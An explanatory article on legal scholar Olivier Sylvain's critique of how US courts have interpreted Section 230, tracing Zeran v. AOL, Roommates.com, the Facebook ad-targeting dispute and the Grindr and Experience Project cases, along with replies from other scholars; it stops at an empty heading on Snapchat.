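# Olivier Sylvain's critique of Section 230 case law from Zeran to Gonzalez v. Google

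## Section 230 and the Zeran decision

Section 230 is a 1996 US statute that protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Courts have read it broadly since 1997, and the legal scholar Olivier Sylvain argues that they have read it too broadly. He says Congress protected services that host other people's words, and judges then extended that protection to how companies design their pages and how they sort, target and promote what users supply, largely to hold attention and gather data for advertisers. Sylvain adds in *Platform Realism, Informational Inequality, and Section 230 Reform* (2021) that consumers, above all historically marginalized groups, bear the resulting harm, and that courts generally dismiss their suits before discovery.

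A motion to dismiss asks a court to end a lawsuit at the start because the claim would fail legally even if every alleged fact were true. Discovery, when each side must hand over documents and testimony, comes later, so a company that wins the motion does not have to disclose how its product works.

Sylvain is a law professor at Fordham University. From 2021 to 2023, he was senior adviser to the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency. His book *Reclaiming the Internet* appeared in 2026.

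### Publishers and distributors before 1996

American defamation law has long treated publishers and distributors of other people's words differently. A newspaper that prints a defamatory letter is a publisher, and is liable for the letter much as its writer is, even if the editors did not know it was defamatory. A bookstore, library or newsstand is a distributor, and is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamatory matter. The distributor's lighter duty has constitutional support. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they had not read them, because sellers would then stock only books they had inspected.

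Courts sometimes treated the owner of a surface as the publisher of what others wrote on it. Skorup and Huddleston (2019), in *The Erosion of Publisher Liability in American Law*, cite rulings against a Massachusetts railroad in 1889, over a notice on a company bulletin board, and a California tavern in 1952, over a message on the bathroom wall. In both cases, the owner knew or had reason to know of the writing and left it up. For the mass media, however, courts were limiting liability. Florida's supreme court refused in 1933 to hold a newspaper strictly liable for reprinting a news agency's dispatch, since no paper could realistically verify every item. Pennsylvania's supreme court later took a similar view of an ad-libbed insult to a hotel on NBC radio. Skorup and Huddleston conclude that courts would have arrived at something like Section 230 without Congress, only more slowly. The trend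 is well documented, but their conclusion about where it would have led is a guess.

Courts began hearing cases about online services in the early 1990s. CompuServe offered subscribers more than 150 forums, and an outside contractor ran the one on journalism. Rumorville, a newsletter in that forum, called a rival product a "start-up scam", and the rival's makers sued CompuServe. Rumorville's publisher uploaded each issue directly, so CompuServe had no chance to read it first. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York likened the service to a for-profit electronic library with no more editorial control than a newsstand. The court treated CompuServe as a distributor and ruled in its favor because nothing showed that it knew or had reason to know of the statements. *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*, a set of course readings from Software & Internet Law, reprints the decision.

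Prodigy lost four years later because it moderated what its users posted. The company sold itself as a family service and compared itself in the press to a responsible newspaper. Its software screened every posting for offensive language, and its "Board Leaders" enforced content guidelines and could delete messages. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its Money Talk board accused Stratton Oakmont, Jordan Belfort's brokerage, of criminal fraud. Prodigy argued that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand, but in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) Justice Stuart Ain held that it was a publisher. Ain agreed with *Cubby* that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores, but he found that Prodigy had given up that position by its "conscious choice" to exercise editorial control. He dismissed the worry that other networks would now stop moderating, reasoning that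 customers would pay for a cleaner service and so cover the added legal risk.

Few others were as relaxed. Under the two rulings, a service that deleted some messages became legally responsible for all the ones it missed, but it would have kept the legal protection of a newsstand if it had deleted none. The *New York Times* reported that AOL's general counsel hoped services would not have to choose between monitoring their boards and avoiding liability.

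### What Congress enacted

Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote the text that became Section 230. Alan Rozenshtein's *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230* (2024) traces how it became law. Senator James Exon had proposed a Communications Decency Act that made it a crime to knowingly send indecent messages to minors. Cox and Wyden offered their bill as an alternative, under which services would moderate voluntarily. The House-Senate conference committee put both into one act, for reasons that remain unclear. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down Exon's criminal penalties, leaving only the Cox-Wyden text in force.

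Section 230 is titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. Its central clause, Section 230(c)(1), provides that no one who runs or uses an "interactive computer service" may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". An interactive computer service is roughly what lawyers now call an intermediary, a service that carries, hosts or arranges content made by its users. An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The clause therefore does not protect a service from liability for content it creates or develops itself.

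Section 230(c)(2) separately protects a service's good-faith decisions to restrict access to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". It also protects those who supply filtering tools. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims.

Congress meant to overturn *Stratton Oakmont*, which the committee named as a purpose in its report, but how much further it meant to go is less clear. Congress could have provided only that a service does not become a publisher by moderating. In the half page it gave the section, the committee discussed only protection for those who restrict access to objectionable material. But (c)(1) does not make protection depend on moderation. Cox and Wyden, the sponsors, have since said that they intended to do more than reverse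 *Stratton Oakmont*. Rozenshtein does not treat their word as conclusive, since Congress passed their text inside a law whose main aim was to get indecent material off the internet.

### Zeran v. America Online

On April 25, 1995, six days after the bombing of the federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. Buyers were to call "Ken" at a Seattle number. The number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. He could not change it because he ran his business from home. Angry calls and death threats began at once. Zeran phoned AOL the same day, and an employee told him that the company would take the message down but did not post retractions.

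A new advertisement appeared the next day, and more followed over the next four days, also offering bumper stickers and key chains. Zeran called AOL repeatedly, and its staff told him that they would soon close the account responsible. By April 30 he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. On May 1 an Oklahoma City radio announcer read the first message on the air and urged listeners to call, after which the local police kept watch on Zeran's house. The calls did not fall to fifteen a day until mid-May, after a newspaper had exposed the hoax and the station had apologized.

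Zeran sued the station and then, in April 1996, AOL. He never sued the poster, whom he could not identify, which he blamed on AOL's poor records. He claimed that AOL was negligent because, once he had given notice, it had a duty to remove the messages promptly, tell subscribers that they were false, and screen for similar messages. AOL replied that Section 230, which had taken effect two months before he filed, barred the suit. It won on a motion for judgment on the pleadings, which is similar to a motion to dismiss but is filed after the defendant answers the complaint. The courts therefore ruled against Zeran while accepting his factual allegations as true.

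The Fourth Circuit affirmed unanimously in November 1997, becoming the first federal appeals court to interpret the section, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted in *Court finds America Online protected from suit over content* (1997). In *Zeran v. America Online, Incorporated* (1997), Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson read the section's text as creating an immunity from any claim that would make a service liable for information originating with a user. He concluded that it therefore bars suits over a publisher's decisions to run, hold back, change or remove an item, which he called "traditional editorial functions."

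Zeran responded with a good argument that distributor liability survives Section 230, because Congress wrote "publisher" and the common law distinguishes publishers from distributors. He said AOL had notice and should be liable, as a bookseller with notice would be.

Wilkinson rejected the argument because of how defamation law defines publication. Zeran called his claim negligence, but the injury came from a defamatory statement, and only someone who publishes a statement can be liable for defamation. Publication includes repeating a statement and failing to remove one that somebody else has posted, and the leading treatise on torts accordingly counted distributors as publishers. Wilkinson therefore held that distributor liability was "merely a subset, or a species, of publisher liability", and he read *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* as applying different standards of fault within that category.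 He also held that a service remains a publisher after it receives notice of a defamatory message, because deciding whether to leave, edit or withdraw the message is a publisher's decision.

The older cases about walls and notice boards do not fully support either side. The California court called the tavern's inaction republication, which supports Wilkinson, but it also required that the tavern have reason to know of the message, which supports Zeran. These cases cannot settle whether Congress used "publisher" in the treatise's wide sense or in the narrower sense a court had just used to decide Prodigy's case. Wilkinson's argument, however, did not depend only on the meaning of that word.

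He also argued that liability on notice would restrict speech. Each complaint, from anyone and about any message, would require a quick investigation, a legal judgment about defamation and an immediate decision about whether to leave the message up. A print publisher might manage that, but a service with millions of users could not. Because a service would risk liability only for leaving a message up, it would tend to remove whatever drew a complaint, defamatory or not. Anyone who disliked what another person had written could exploit this at no cost by sending a notice.

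Congress had wanted to remove the disincentive to self-policing that *Stratton Oakmont* created, and Wilkinson thought that liability on notice would bring it back in another form. A service that screened its boards would find more doubtful messages, and each discovery would count as knowledge that supported the next lawsuit, so the safe course would be not to screen. Without that threat, services could screen as they liked, and the court inferred from the statute's declared purposes that they would. This reasoning explains why liability might stop a service from moderating, but not why a service without liability would start, except to meet the demands of its customers and its own standards.

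Zeran's last argument on the statute's scope was that courts should presume Congress leaves the common law unchanged unless it speaks directly to the matter. Wilkinson answered that Congress had done so by choosing the word "publisher".

Even people who like the result in Zeran have trouble with the facts. Jonathan Zittrain's *CDA 230 Then and Now* (2017), an essay broadly favorable to the immunity, identifies the repeated warnings to AOL as the hardest part of the case, because knowing about a bad message and having no duty to act is different from letting one through among millions. Zittrain writes that AOL did nothing even after the warnings. The opinion is less definite, since it records promises of removal and a dispute over when AOL took down the first message.

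### From Zeran to Roommates.com

Other courts soon followed *Zeran*, including in cases beyond ordinary libel. In 2001 Florida's supreme court applied it to a mother's negligence suit against AOL over a user who had marketed sexual images of her son in its chat rooms. California's supreme court accepted *Zeran*'s reading of "publisher" in 2006, and the First Circuit held a year later that the immunity continues after notice. By the end of 2017, every federal circuit to consider the rule had applied it, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Zeran v. AOL and Its Inconsistent Legacy* (2017). The Texas Supreme Court still quoted Wilkinson on distributors in 2021.

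Because courts read "publisher" so widely, plaintiffs had more to gain from the other half of the clause, which limits Section 230(c)(1) to information from *another* content provider. A service that helps to develop content is also a provider of it, but the statute does not define "development". Counting any assistance as development would make every search engine a developer of what it finds and the immunity worthless, while counting none would leave the word with no function.

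The most influential answer is the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). The website matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. Before using it, subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and give their preferences for a roommate on the same points. They chose from answers that the site supplied. A blank box for additional comments followed. Two fair housing groups sued, alleging that these features violated federal and state housing discrimination laws.

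Chief Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for the majority, found that Section 230 did not protect the site's questions, because Roommates.com had written them. It did not protect the profiles built from the answers either. Subscribers supplied the facts, but the site required them to answer as a condition of service and wrote the permitted replies, so it was at least partly the developer of the profiles. The search and email systems were also unprotected, because they used those answers to decide which listings a subscriber could see. Kozinski distinguished them from ordinary search engines, which do not filter by criteria that are themselves allegedly unlawful.

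The site kept its Section 230 protection for the comments box. Some users stated blunt racial and religious preferences there, but the site had not asked for them and published the comments unedited.

These distinctions rest on the material contribution test, under which a service develops content, and loses protection for it, only if it contributes materially to what makes the content allegedly unlawful. Displaying the content, spreading it, or improving it in some unrelated way is not enough. Kozinski gave the example of an editor working on a user's message that a certain person did not steal a painting. The editor would keep immunity after correcting the spelling but lose it by deleting the word "not", because that edit makes an innocent sentence libelous.

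Three of the eleven judges dissented in part. Judge Margaret McKeown thought that menus and search filters merely organize what users say, and objected that the majority had confused whether the site was immune with whether it had discriminated unlawfully, which no court had yet decided. When the case came back in 2012, the court held in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com, LLC*, in an opinion by Kozinski, that the housing laws do not govern the choice of a roommate. Roommates.com thus won the case despite losing its immunity for the questionnaire, the profiles and the search system, because a defendant without Section 230 immunity can still argue every other defense.

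## Sylvain's case against the Zeran reading, 2017 to 2018

Olivier Sylvain published his objections to *Zeran* in three pieces between November 2017 and April 2018. The first was an essay for *The Recorder*, a legal newspaper that ran a series of commentaries for the decision's twentieth anniversary. The essay's title, as listed in Goldman's *Commemorating the 20 Year Anniversary of Zeran v. AOL* (2017), includes the phrase "Cyberlibertarian Hack of §230 Has Run Its Course". Sylvain made the argument at length in a law review article, *Intermediary Design Duties* (2018). He then applied it to discrimination in a shorter essay, *Discriminatory Designs on User Data*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2018 with replies from other scholars.

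Sylvain argues from both what Congress wrote in 1996 and how internet companies now make money. A reader could accept Wilkinson's interpretation of the statute in *Zeran* and still agree with Sylvain that the rule has aged badly.

### The Good Samaritan heading

Congress gave Section 230(c) the heading "Protection for 'Good Samaritan' blocking and screening of offensive material". American states have Good Samaritan laws to protect people who help strangers, because the common law does not require them to help but may hold them liable if they help badly. Sylvain thinks Congress wanted similar protection online for services that try to clean up what their users post.

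Sylvain treats Section 230(c)(2) as the operative part of the statute because it protects companies for taking voluntary, good-faith steps to restrict objectionable material. He reads Section 230(c)(1) as only defining which companies are eligible for that protection. Courts instead treated (c)(1) as an immunity that does not require such steps, so the law, he writes, protects "the apathetic service provider as much as the do-gooder".

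Sylvain supports this with two ordinary rules of interpretation: specific provisions prevail over general ones, and Congress does not make enormous changes in vague language. He also argues that "publisher" is a term from defamation law with no obvious bearing on fraud or unfair competition. Besides defamation, he says, the only harm Congress clearly had in mind was material unsuitable for children.

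Sylvain is mistaken when he writes that the *Zeran* panel did not identify which clause it was applying, a claim he repeated in his 2021 essay. Wilkinson quoted (c)(1) in full, with its number, immediately before he described the immunity, and Sylvain himself describes the holding as resting on (c)(1) in his article's second footnote. He is more persuasive when he says that Wilkinson relied on Congress's wish to encourage self-regulation, which fits (c)(2) better, to justify a protection that does not depend on self-regulation.

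His alternative reading also has a textual problem. If Section 230(c)(1) only identifies which companies are eligible for protection, it has almost no effect. Yet it is worded as a prohibition ("No provider or user … shall be treated"), and Congress put its definitions in a different subsection. Section 230(c)(2) most naturally covers a service sued for taking a message down, whereas Stratton Oakmont had sued Prodigy over messages it left up. Sylvain could answer that Prodigy became liable because it screened messages, so (c)(2) would have protected it. This reading is possible, and it would leave a service that never moderates with only the common law's protection, which is roughly what he wants.

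Some judges have been sympathetic to this view. In *Doe v. GTE* (2003), Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit noted that (c)(1) can be read in several ways, and that if it protects everyone equally, companies can be expected to "take the do-nothing option", since precautions cost money. The Ninth Circuit replied in *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) that (c)(2) provides additional protection. A company that helped to write a post, and so falls outside (c)(1), can still use (c)(2) if someone sues it for deleting material. This reading gives each clause a purpose, but it does not explain the heading.

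### What Congress wanted, and where the law was going

Defenders of *Zeran* think the court got the statute's purpose right. Cathy Gellis's Techdirt article for the anniversary series, *The First Hard Case* (2020), praises the judges for keeping to a principled reading of the statute even though the facts favored the opposite result. Sylvain answers that the legislative history is thin, and that neither the committee report nor the members' speeches address liability after notice or any duty to screen.

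The floor debate quoted in his footnotes supports *Zeran* more than he acknowledges. Representative Bob Goodlatte said that services could not take responsibility for editing out material that would soon arrive at thousands of pages a day. Representative Zoe Lofgren compared holding services liable to blaming the mailman for the contents of a plain brown envelope. Both made Wilkinson's point about scale a year or more before he did. But neither was discussing a company that already knew about a particular message, which was the situation Zeran complained about.

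The sponsors' later remarks do not settle the matter, because they are recollections from more than twenty years after the event and they support both sides. The sponsors have claimed that they meant to do more than reverse *Stratton Oakmont*. But *Section 230's Challenge to Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (Citron, 2018), one of the replies to Sylvain, quotes Cox as saying that "judge-made law has drifted away from the original purpose of the statute". In Cox's view, sites that solicit unlawful material should not be immune.

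Sylvain also says that the broad immunity was never inevitable. The common law has often held employers and hosts liable for other people's wrongs because they are well placed to prevent them. Skorup and Huddleston's history of mass-media cases suggests a trend in the opposite direction. Frye (2017), in *The Possible Redundancy of §230*, goes further and argues that AOL was not liable to Zeran under the common law either. Zeran's repeated calls are an obvious problem for that argument, since a distributor with notice could be liable. Even if Frye is right, the argument supports only the result in *Zeran*, not the rule that later courts applied to many other claims, including some that might have succeeded without Section 230.

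### Does immunity discourage moderation?

Wilkinson expected services to police themselves once they no longer feared liability for what they missed. Sylvain says the immunity has had the opposite effect, and he borrows the economists' term "moral hazard", the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

Sylvain puts the claim in a weaker and a stronger form without distinguishing them. Sometimes he says that the law gives services no incentive to help the victims of abuse, which is correct, because a service that ignores every complaint has the same protection under (c)(1) as one that answers them all. Elsewhere he says the doctrine dissuades services from helping, which is harder to defend. Moderators cost money, but under *Zeran* a service takes on no legal risk by hiring them.

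The evidence in Sylvain's own writing is mixed. He accepts that consumer demand and a sense of corporate responsibility can lead companies to moderate, even though Section 230 doesn't require them to. Reddit, long proud of its hands-off approach, began banning involuntary pornography, incitement and harassment in 2015. Users retaliated by voting racist and misogynist attacks on its Asian American chief executive to the front page, and the company later tightened its rules again. Google demoted sites that carried fake news, and Facebook brought in fact-checkers.

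He contrasts them with Backpage, a classified-advertising site where users were known to traffic minors for sex, and TheDirty, a gossip site that invited derogatory posts about young women. Courts found both immune. The difference seems to be who the customers are. Abuse drives people away from a general social network, so the company has a reason to remove it. On a site whose visitors come for the abuse, the victims are not the customers, so market pressure does little to protect them.

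*Doe v. MySpace* (2008) is a less extreme case. About 22 percent of MySpace's users were minors, and many lied about their age. A girl called Julie in the court papers claimed to be eighteen, which kept her profile public. A nineteen-year-old man she met through the site sexually assaulted her. She and her mother argued that MySpace should have taken basic safety measures, but the Fifth Circuit treated the claim as one about publishing Julie's information and affirmed its dismissal. Sylvain contrasts this with copyright law, under which a service that actually knows of infringing material must remove it. He thinks it odd that a statute concerned with protecting children should require less of a company that knows children are at risk.

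Daphne Keller, a former associate general counsel at Google, thinks copyright shows the danger of services removing too much. In *Toward a Clearer Conversation About Platform Liability* (2018), she cites research on notice-and-takedown systems showing that false accusations are common and that companies often simply comply. Ecuador's government, for example, used spurious copyright claims to suppress criticism and videos of police brutality. She agrees with Sylvain that vulnerable groups suffer most when services remove too little, but growing evidence suggests that they also suffer disproportionately when services remove too much. Keller adds that start-ups can't afford the lawyers and large teams of moderators that big companies can.

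Sylvain answers that abuse already silences people. Citron agrees, citing ten years of research on women and sexual minorities whom harassers have driven offline. Neither side measures one loss of speech against the other, and it is not clear how anyone could. David Pozen's introduction to the exchange, *Intermediary Immunity and Discriminatory Designs* (2018), summarizes a third reply, in which James Grimmelmann argues that any rule will lead services to remove some good speech or keep some bad speech. The right choice depends on how often each mistake happens, how much it matters, and how cheaply a service can tell good speech from bad.

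### Design and discrimination

Sylvain's most original claim is that a modern service's design determines what form a message takes, who sees it and how long it lasts, whereas AOL's bulletin board relayed messages. Twitter's acceptance of pseudonyms encourages both candor and harassment, and Snapchat's disappearing messages make misconduct harder to record. He thinks the companies make these choices knowing roughly what will follow, though he does not consider the choices wicked.

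Airbnb is one of Sylvain's two main examples. The company asks guests for their real names and encourages photographs so that hosts will trust them. Hosts can also learn a good deal about a guest's race from this information. Researchers connected with Harvard Business School found that guests with distinctively African-American names received a positive response about 42 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guests with distinctively white names. Airbnb commissioned a civil rights attorney to study the problem and adopted her recommendations, but it kept the photographs. It also promoted an instant-booking option that does not require an elaborate profile. Sylvain objects that this leaves guests to choose between a friendly reception and fair treatment.

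Keller doubts that Section 230 has much to do with discrimination on Airbnb. She is not sure that hosts break federal housing law when they discriminate in renting out shared homes, given the Ninth Circuit's 2012 ruling on roommates. She also does not think Airbnb would break that law by requiring photographs, which have legitimate uses. If the requirement were unlawful, she says, Airbnb would probably have no immunity, because the 2008 *Roommates.com* decision already denies protection to a site that makes users supply unlawful information. This is a strong reply to the example as Sylvain uses it, because changing Section 230 would not help a guest who has no claim under housing law.

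Keller makes the same kind of distinction about Sylvain's example of "Jew hater", an advertising category generated by Facebook's software. The category is repugnant, but American law does not forbid advertising to such people, so there was no liability for Section 230 to block. Other practices Sylvain condemns, such as using people's data in ways they did not expect, belong in her view to privacy and consumer law, where US protections are weak. She does accept that his argument matters for material such as nonconsensual pornography, where the content itself may be unlawful.

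Sylvain says the immunity rests on the premise that online services are passive conduits, and that this premise is now false. This criticism does not fit *Zeran* itself, because Wilkinson's opinion protected a publisher's decisions to run, change or withdraw material, and a company that makes those decisions is not a mere conduit. Congress's definitions even include suppliers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". The language of passivity comes more from later decisions such as *Roommates.com*, where the court protected the comments box because the site "passively displayed" what people wrote.

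Keller also thinks neutrality would make a poor legal test. A search engine exists to rank things, and even a social network that lists posts by date has chosen an order. A knitting forum that removes political rants is not neutral either, but few people would want it to lose protection for that.

### The 2018 proposal

A narrower version of Sylvain's point survives these objections. Some of what companies do with user data is not publishing in any ordinary sense, and two decisions offer some support for his argument.

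In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a building contractor emailed a museum-security website to say he suspected a client of owning art looted by the Nazis. The man who ran the site posted the email, and the client sued. The Ninth Circuit held that information counts as "provided" by someone else only if a reasonable recipient would think the sender meant it for publication, and sent the case back for more facts on that question. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), a federal court in California refused Facebook immunity for turning people's names, pictures and "likes" into advertising endorsements without their consent. Keller, too, cites *Fraley* as proof that Section 230 does not bar such claims.

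Sylvain wants courts to extend this thinking by examining, in each case, how a service elicits content from its users and how far it exploits that content in other markets. A service would keep its immunity if it was a true conduit or took good-faith steps to block unlawful material. It would lose immunity when it processed and published user data in other markets in ways from which users "do not knowingly or directly benefit".

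He expects this to expose both Facebook and Airbnb to liability, but it fits Airbnb badly. Airbnb reserves the right to sell members' information to travel companies, which has no connection with a host turning away a Black guest. A court would therefore remove protection for one activity because of another. Sylvain does not say how closely the data sales must be connected to the harm.

He also argues that immunity should give way when a plaintiff sues on behalf of the public to enforce a statute. His examples are *Roommates.com*, where the plaintiffs were fair housing groups, and *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), where the Federal Trade Commission sued a website that sold people's telephone records. The Tenth Circuit denied Accusearch immunity because it had paid researchers to obtain records it knew were confidential. But in 2008 the Seventh Circuit ruled against a civil rights group that had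 sued Craigslist over housing ads stating racial and other preferences. The court said Congress would have written an exception for fair housing law if it had wanted one. The better explanation of the two cases Sylvain cites is that each company helped produce the unlawful content.

### Facebook's "ethnic affinity" ads

Facebook is the better test of his proposal. In 2014 it launched a service that let advertisers target narrow groups of users. Software sorted people by what they liked, shared and read, and gave them labels such as "ethnic affinity". Users did not choose this label. A landlord could show an apartment ad only to people with an African-American affinity, or hide it from them. The Fair Housing Act prohibits housing advertisements that indicate a racial preference.

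The news organization ProPublica exposed the feature in October 2016, and users filed a class action within a week. Facebook renamed the category "multicultural affinity", banned its use for housing, job and credit ads, and made advertisers certify that they obeyed the law. A year later, ProPublica reported that housing advertisers could still exclude people by race.

Under the material contribution test, Facebook's immunity depended on whether it had helped make the ads unlawful. The company called its service a "neutral tool". It had not asked users their race or required advertisers to exclude anyone. Most uses of the categories were harmless, such as advertising hair products to Black women. The Craigslist decision also favored Facebook, since that site had avoided liability for ads that were discriminatory on their face.

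Unlike Craigslist, which offered a blank space, Facebook offered categories for choosing an audience. No landlord could have picked out those audiences without Facebook's sorting, so Sylvain calls its contribution "indispensable". That makes the case more like the one about the menus on Roommates.com. An important difference is that Roommates.com made every subscriber answer the disputed questions to find a room, while Facebook's label raised a housing-law problem only when an advertiser used it for housing. Sylvain gives arguments for both outcomes, and in 2018 a court could reasonably have chosen either.

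Sylvain's own test gives a clearer answer, at least at first. People told Facebook about themselves to keep up with their friends. Facebook turned that information into categories they had never seen and sold advertisers the use of those categories in a separate market. Users did not knowingly benefit, so under his test Facebook has no immunity. But Facebook had also banned discriminatory ads and said it removed them. That looks like the good-faith effort Sylvain would reward, and if it counts, Facebook regains its immunity. He calls the reforms important but inadequate, without explaining how much effort would be enough.

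Losing immunity would not by itself have made Facebook liable. Keller thinks it unclear whether offering a targeting tool with both lawful and unlawful uses breaks housing law. At most, she says, the law would require Facebook to prohibit and remove discriminatory ads, which it said it was already doing, so the problem "may be largely theoretical". ProPublica's second report is a fair answer, because a company that fails to enforce its own policy can apologize and try again, but if the policy were a legal duty, the people harmed could sue.

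Facebook settled with civil rights groups and other plaintiffs in March 2019, before the courts ruled on Section 230. It paid just under $5 million and agreed to build a separate system for housing, job and credit ads, in which advertisers could not target people by age, sex or ZIP code. The plaintiffs got Facebook to change its design, but the settlement bound only the parties and set no precedent for other companies. Sylvain has disclosed that he was a consultant in one of the cases.

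### Citron's alternative

Citron shares Sylvain's aim and most of his reading. She thinks Section 230 should not apply when a plaintiff sues over a design that enables illegal discrimination, because the claim concerns the company's own conduct. She disagrees with him about what to do if judges are unpersuaded. Sylvain said in 2018 that courts could fix the doctrine without new legislation, but also suggested Congress might add an exception for civil rights laws. (By 2021 he was putting more of his hope in Congress.) Citron objects that a list of exceptions will always leave something out, and that Congress is unlikely to keep it up to date.

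She and the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes would instead rewrite (c)(1) to protect only a service that "takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its services". Reasonable steps would depend on the kind of service and change with technology. A network with millions of posts a day could not answer every complaint within a day or two, but it might be able to detect copies of material already found unlawful. Citron answers the objection that such a duty would be ruinous by arguing that employers said the same when courts first recognized claims for sexually hostile workplaces, and that business survived.

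Her version avoids Sylvain's trouble with data sales because it ties immunity to how a company deals with unlawful uses of its service. But many more suits would survive a motion to dismiss and reach discovery, because a judge can seldom decide from the complaint alone whether a company acted reasonably. That usually depends on what the company knew and could have done. Sylvain might count the additional suits as an advantage, but they would include suits against small services that had done nothing wrong.

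## Herrick v. Grindr and the product-design cases

While Sylvain was asking courts to narrow the immunity, plaintiffs' lawyers were trying to avoid it with product-design claims. In these claims, the plaintiff argues that the company's design of its service, rather than anything a user posted, caused the harm. If so, the suit does not treat the company as the publisher of another person's words, and Section 230(c)(1) does not apply. But a user's post is usually involved somewhere, as it was in Matthew Herrick's unsuccessful suit against the dating app Grindr.

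### The fake Grindr profiles

Herrick, a New Yorker, joined Grindr in 2011 and left it in November 2015, when his relationship with a man he had met there became exclusive. They broke up, and in October 2016 the ex-boyfriend began posing as him on the app. The fake profiles used Herrick's photograph and presented him as wanting violent, unprotected sex. By Herrick's account, about 1,100 users responded over the next five months, and as many as sixteen men a day came to his home or to the restaurant where he worked. The ex-boyfriend had told some of them to expect resistance as part of a rape fantasy. One man attacked Herrick's roommate.

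Herrick filed fourteen police reports and obtained an order of protection, but the men kept coming. He and others reported the profiles to Grindr about 100 times and got only automated replies. His lawyers, Goldberg and Ekeland, later wrote in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to the Supreme Court that two rival apps had stopped the same impersonation as soon as they heard of it. In January 2017 a New York judge ordered Grindr to disable the fake accounts. Grindr moved the case to federal court, where Judge Valerie Caproni declined to extend the order.

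Herrick's complaint listed precautions Grindr had not taken. Image-recognition software could have found profiles that used his picture, and keyword searches could have caught the messages sent in his name. Grindr could have blocked particular devices, or users who disguised their location with a virtual private network. It could also have flagged fake accounts linked to his address or his ex-boyfriend's. He argued that an app without these features was a defective product, and that Grindr should have warned people that stalkers could use it.

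Caproni dismissed the design claims in January 2018. She wrote that the absence of a safety feature is "meaningless in a vacuum". In her view, the missing features mattered to Herrick only because they would have made it harder for his ex-boyfriend to post fake profiles or easier for Grindr to remove them, and blocking and removing content are a publisher's tasks. She relied on *Doe v. MySpace* and on a First Circuit decision that treated Backpage's failure to verify phone numbers as an editorial choice. She also found that Grindr's menus, matching software and location function did not meet the material contribution test because they were "neutral assistance", equally available to honest users. The Second Circuit affirmed in an unpublished order in March 2019, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

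Herrick's best argument was that Grindr's own software had guided the men to him and shown them how many feet away he was. The Second Circuit answered that Herrick no longer used the app, so the location must have come from his ex-boyfriend. Herrick's counsel had agreed at a hearing that Grindr did not have his location and that the men learned it from the ex-boyfriend's messages. Goldberg and Ekeland later told the Supreme Court that the question was still open, because Grindr might have kept tracking Herrick or the ex-boyfriend might have faked a phone's position. The location would have been Grindr's own information only if Grindr had kept tracking him.

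Section 230 decided only part of the case. Herrick's fraud and false-advertising claims failed on their merits, partly because Grindr's terms of service disclaimed any duty to monitor users and partly because he had closed his account before the harassment began. His ex-boyfriend could have impersonated him even if Herrick had never joined Grindr. Caproni did not decide whether an app like Grindr counts as a product, so Herrick might have lost the design claims even without Section 230.

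Grindr could not have done most of what Herrick wanted without monitoring or removing what users posted. Matching photographs and searching messages are ways of inspecting content, and disabling a fake profile removes content. But Grindr could have blocked virtual private networks or verified every new user's identity without judging anyone's profile. Caproni's reasoning covered these precautions too, because she considered the purpose of a precaution rather than what Grindr would have had to do to carry it out.

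Techdirt's *Herrick V. Grindr* defends the result by arguing that the ex-boyfriend was the wrongdoer. People were misusing online services in the days of CompuServe, and Congress chose to let victims pursue the wrongdoer instead of the service. Herrick did pursue his ex-boyfriend, but a remedy against the user is worth less when only the company can act quickly, and the police did not arrest the ex-boyfriend until well after Herrick had sued Grindr.

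Sylvain's 2021 essay, *Platform Realism*, cites *Herrick* only in footnotes, to show that courts reject claims about location tracking and refuse to make services adopt safety measures against harms they know about. The second point is accurate, but the first is too simple, given what Herrick's counsel conceded about where the location came from.

### The Experience Project and the Vessel

Sylvain gives more space to *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019). The Experience Project was a social website that let anonymous users type in something about themselves, such as "I like dogs", and matched them with groups of similar people. The site emailed them when others responded. Wesley Greer used it to look for heroin, received one of these emails, and bought from another user. The heroin contained fentanyl and killed him. His mother sued for wrongful death, but the Ninth Circuit held that Section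 230 protected the site. The court reasoned that the site's recommendations and notifications helped users communicate but did not contribute to what was unlawful about their messages.

Sylvain thinks this is backwards, and compares the site with the Vessel, a sixteen-story climbable staircase in Manhattan with waist-high guardrails. Its developers closed it to visitors in January 2021 after a third young person jumped to their death. He argues that online features can also be predictably dangerous even if they look innocuous.

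The comparison is an argument about foresight. An owner who has seen people die on a structure can expect more deaths, even though each one depends on what a visitor does. The owner is also the one who can alter the structure. A website that knows its users are arranging drug sales is in a similar position.

The Vessel comparison works less well as an argument about the remedy. A higher railing protects every visitor without anyone monitoring what they say. The Experience Project could likewise have ended anonymity or email notifications for everybody, but to stop only the notifications about heroin, it would have had to monitor messages to find out which ones concerned heroin. The comparison is also little help on legal duties, since Sylvain does not cite a court that made the developers close the Vessel. The Experience Project closed too, in 2016, despite its immunity. It blamed "bad apples",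 meaning a sexual predator and a murderer who had found victims there.

### Snapchat's Speed Filter

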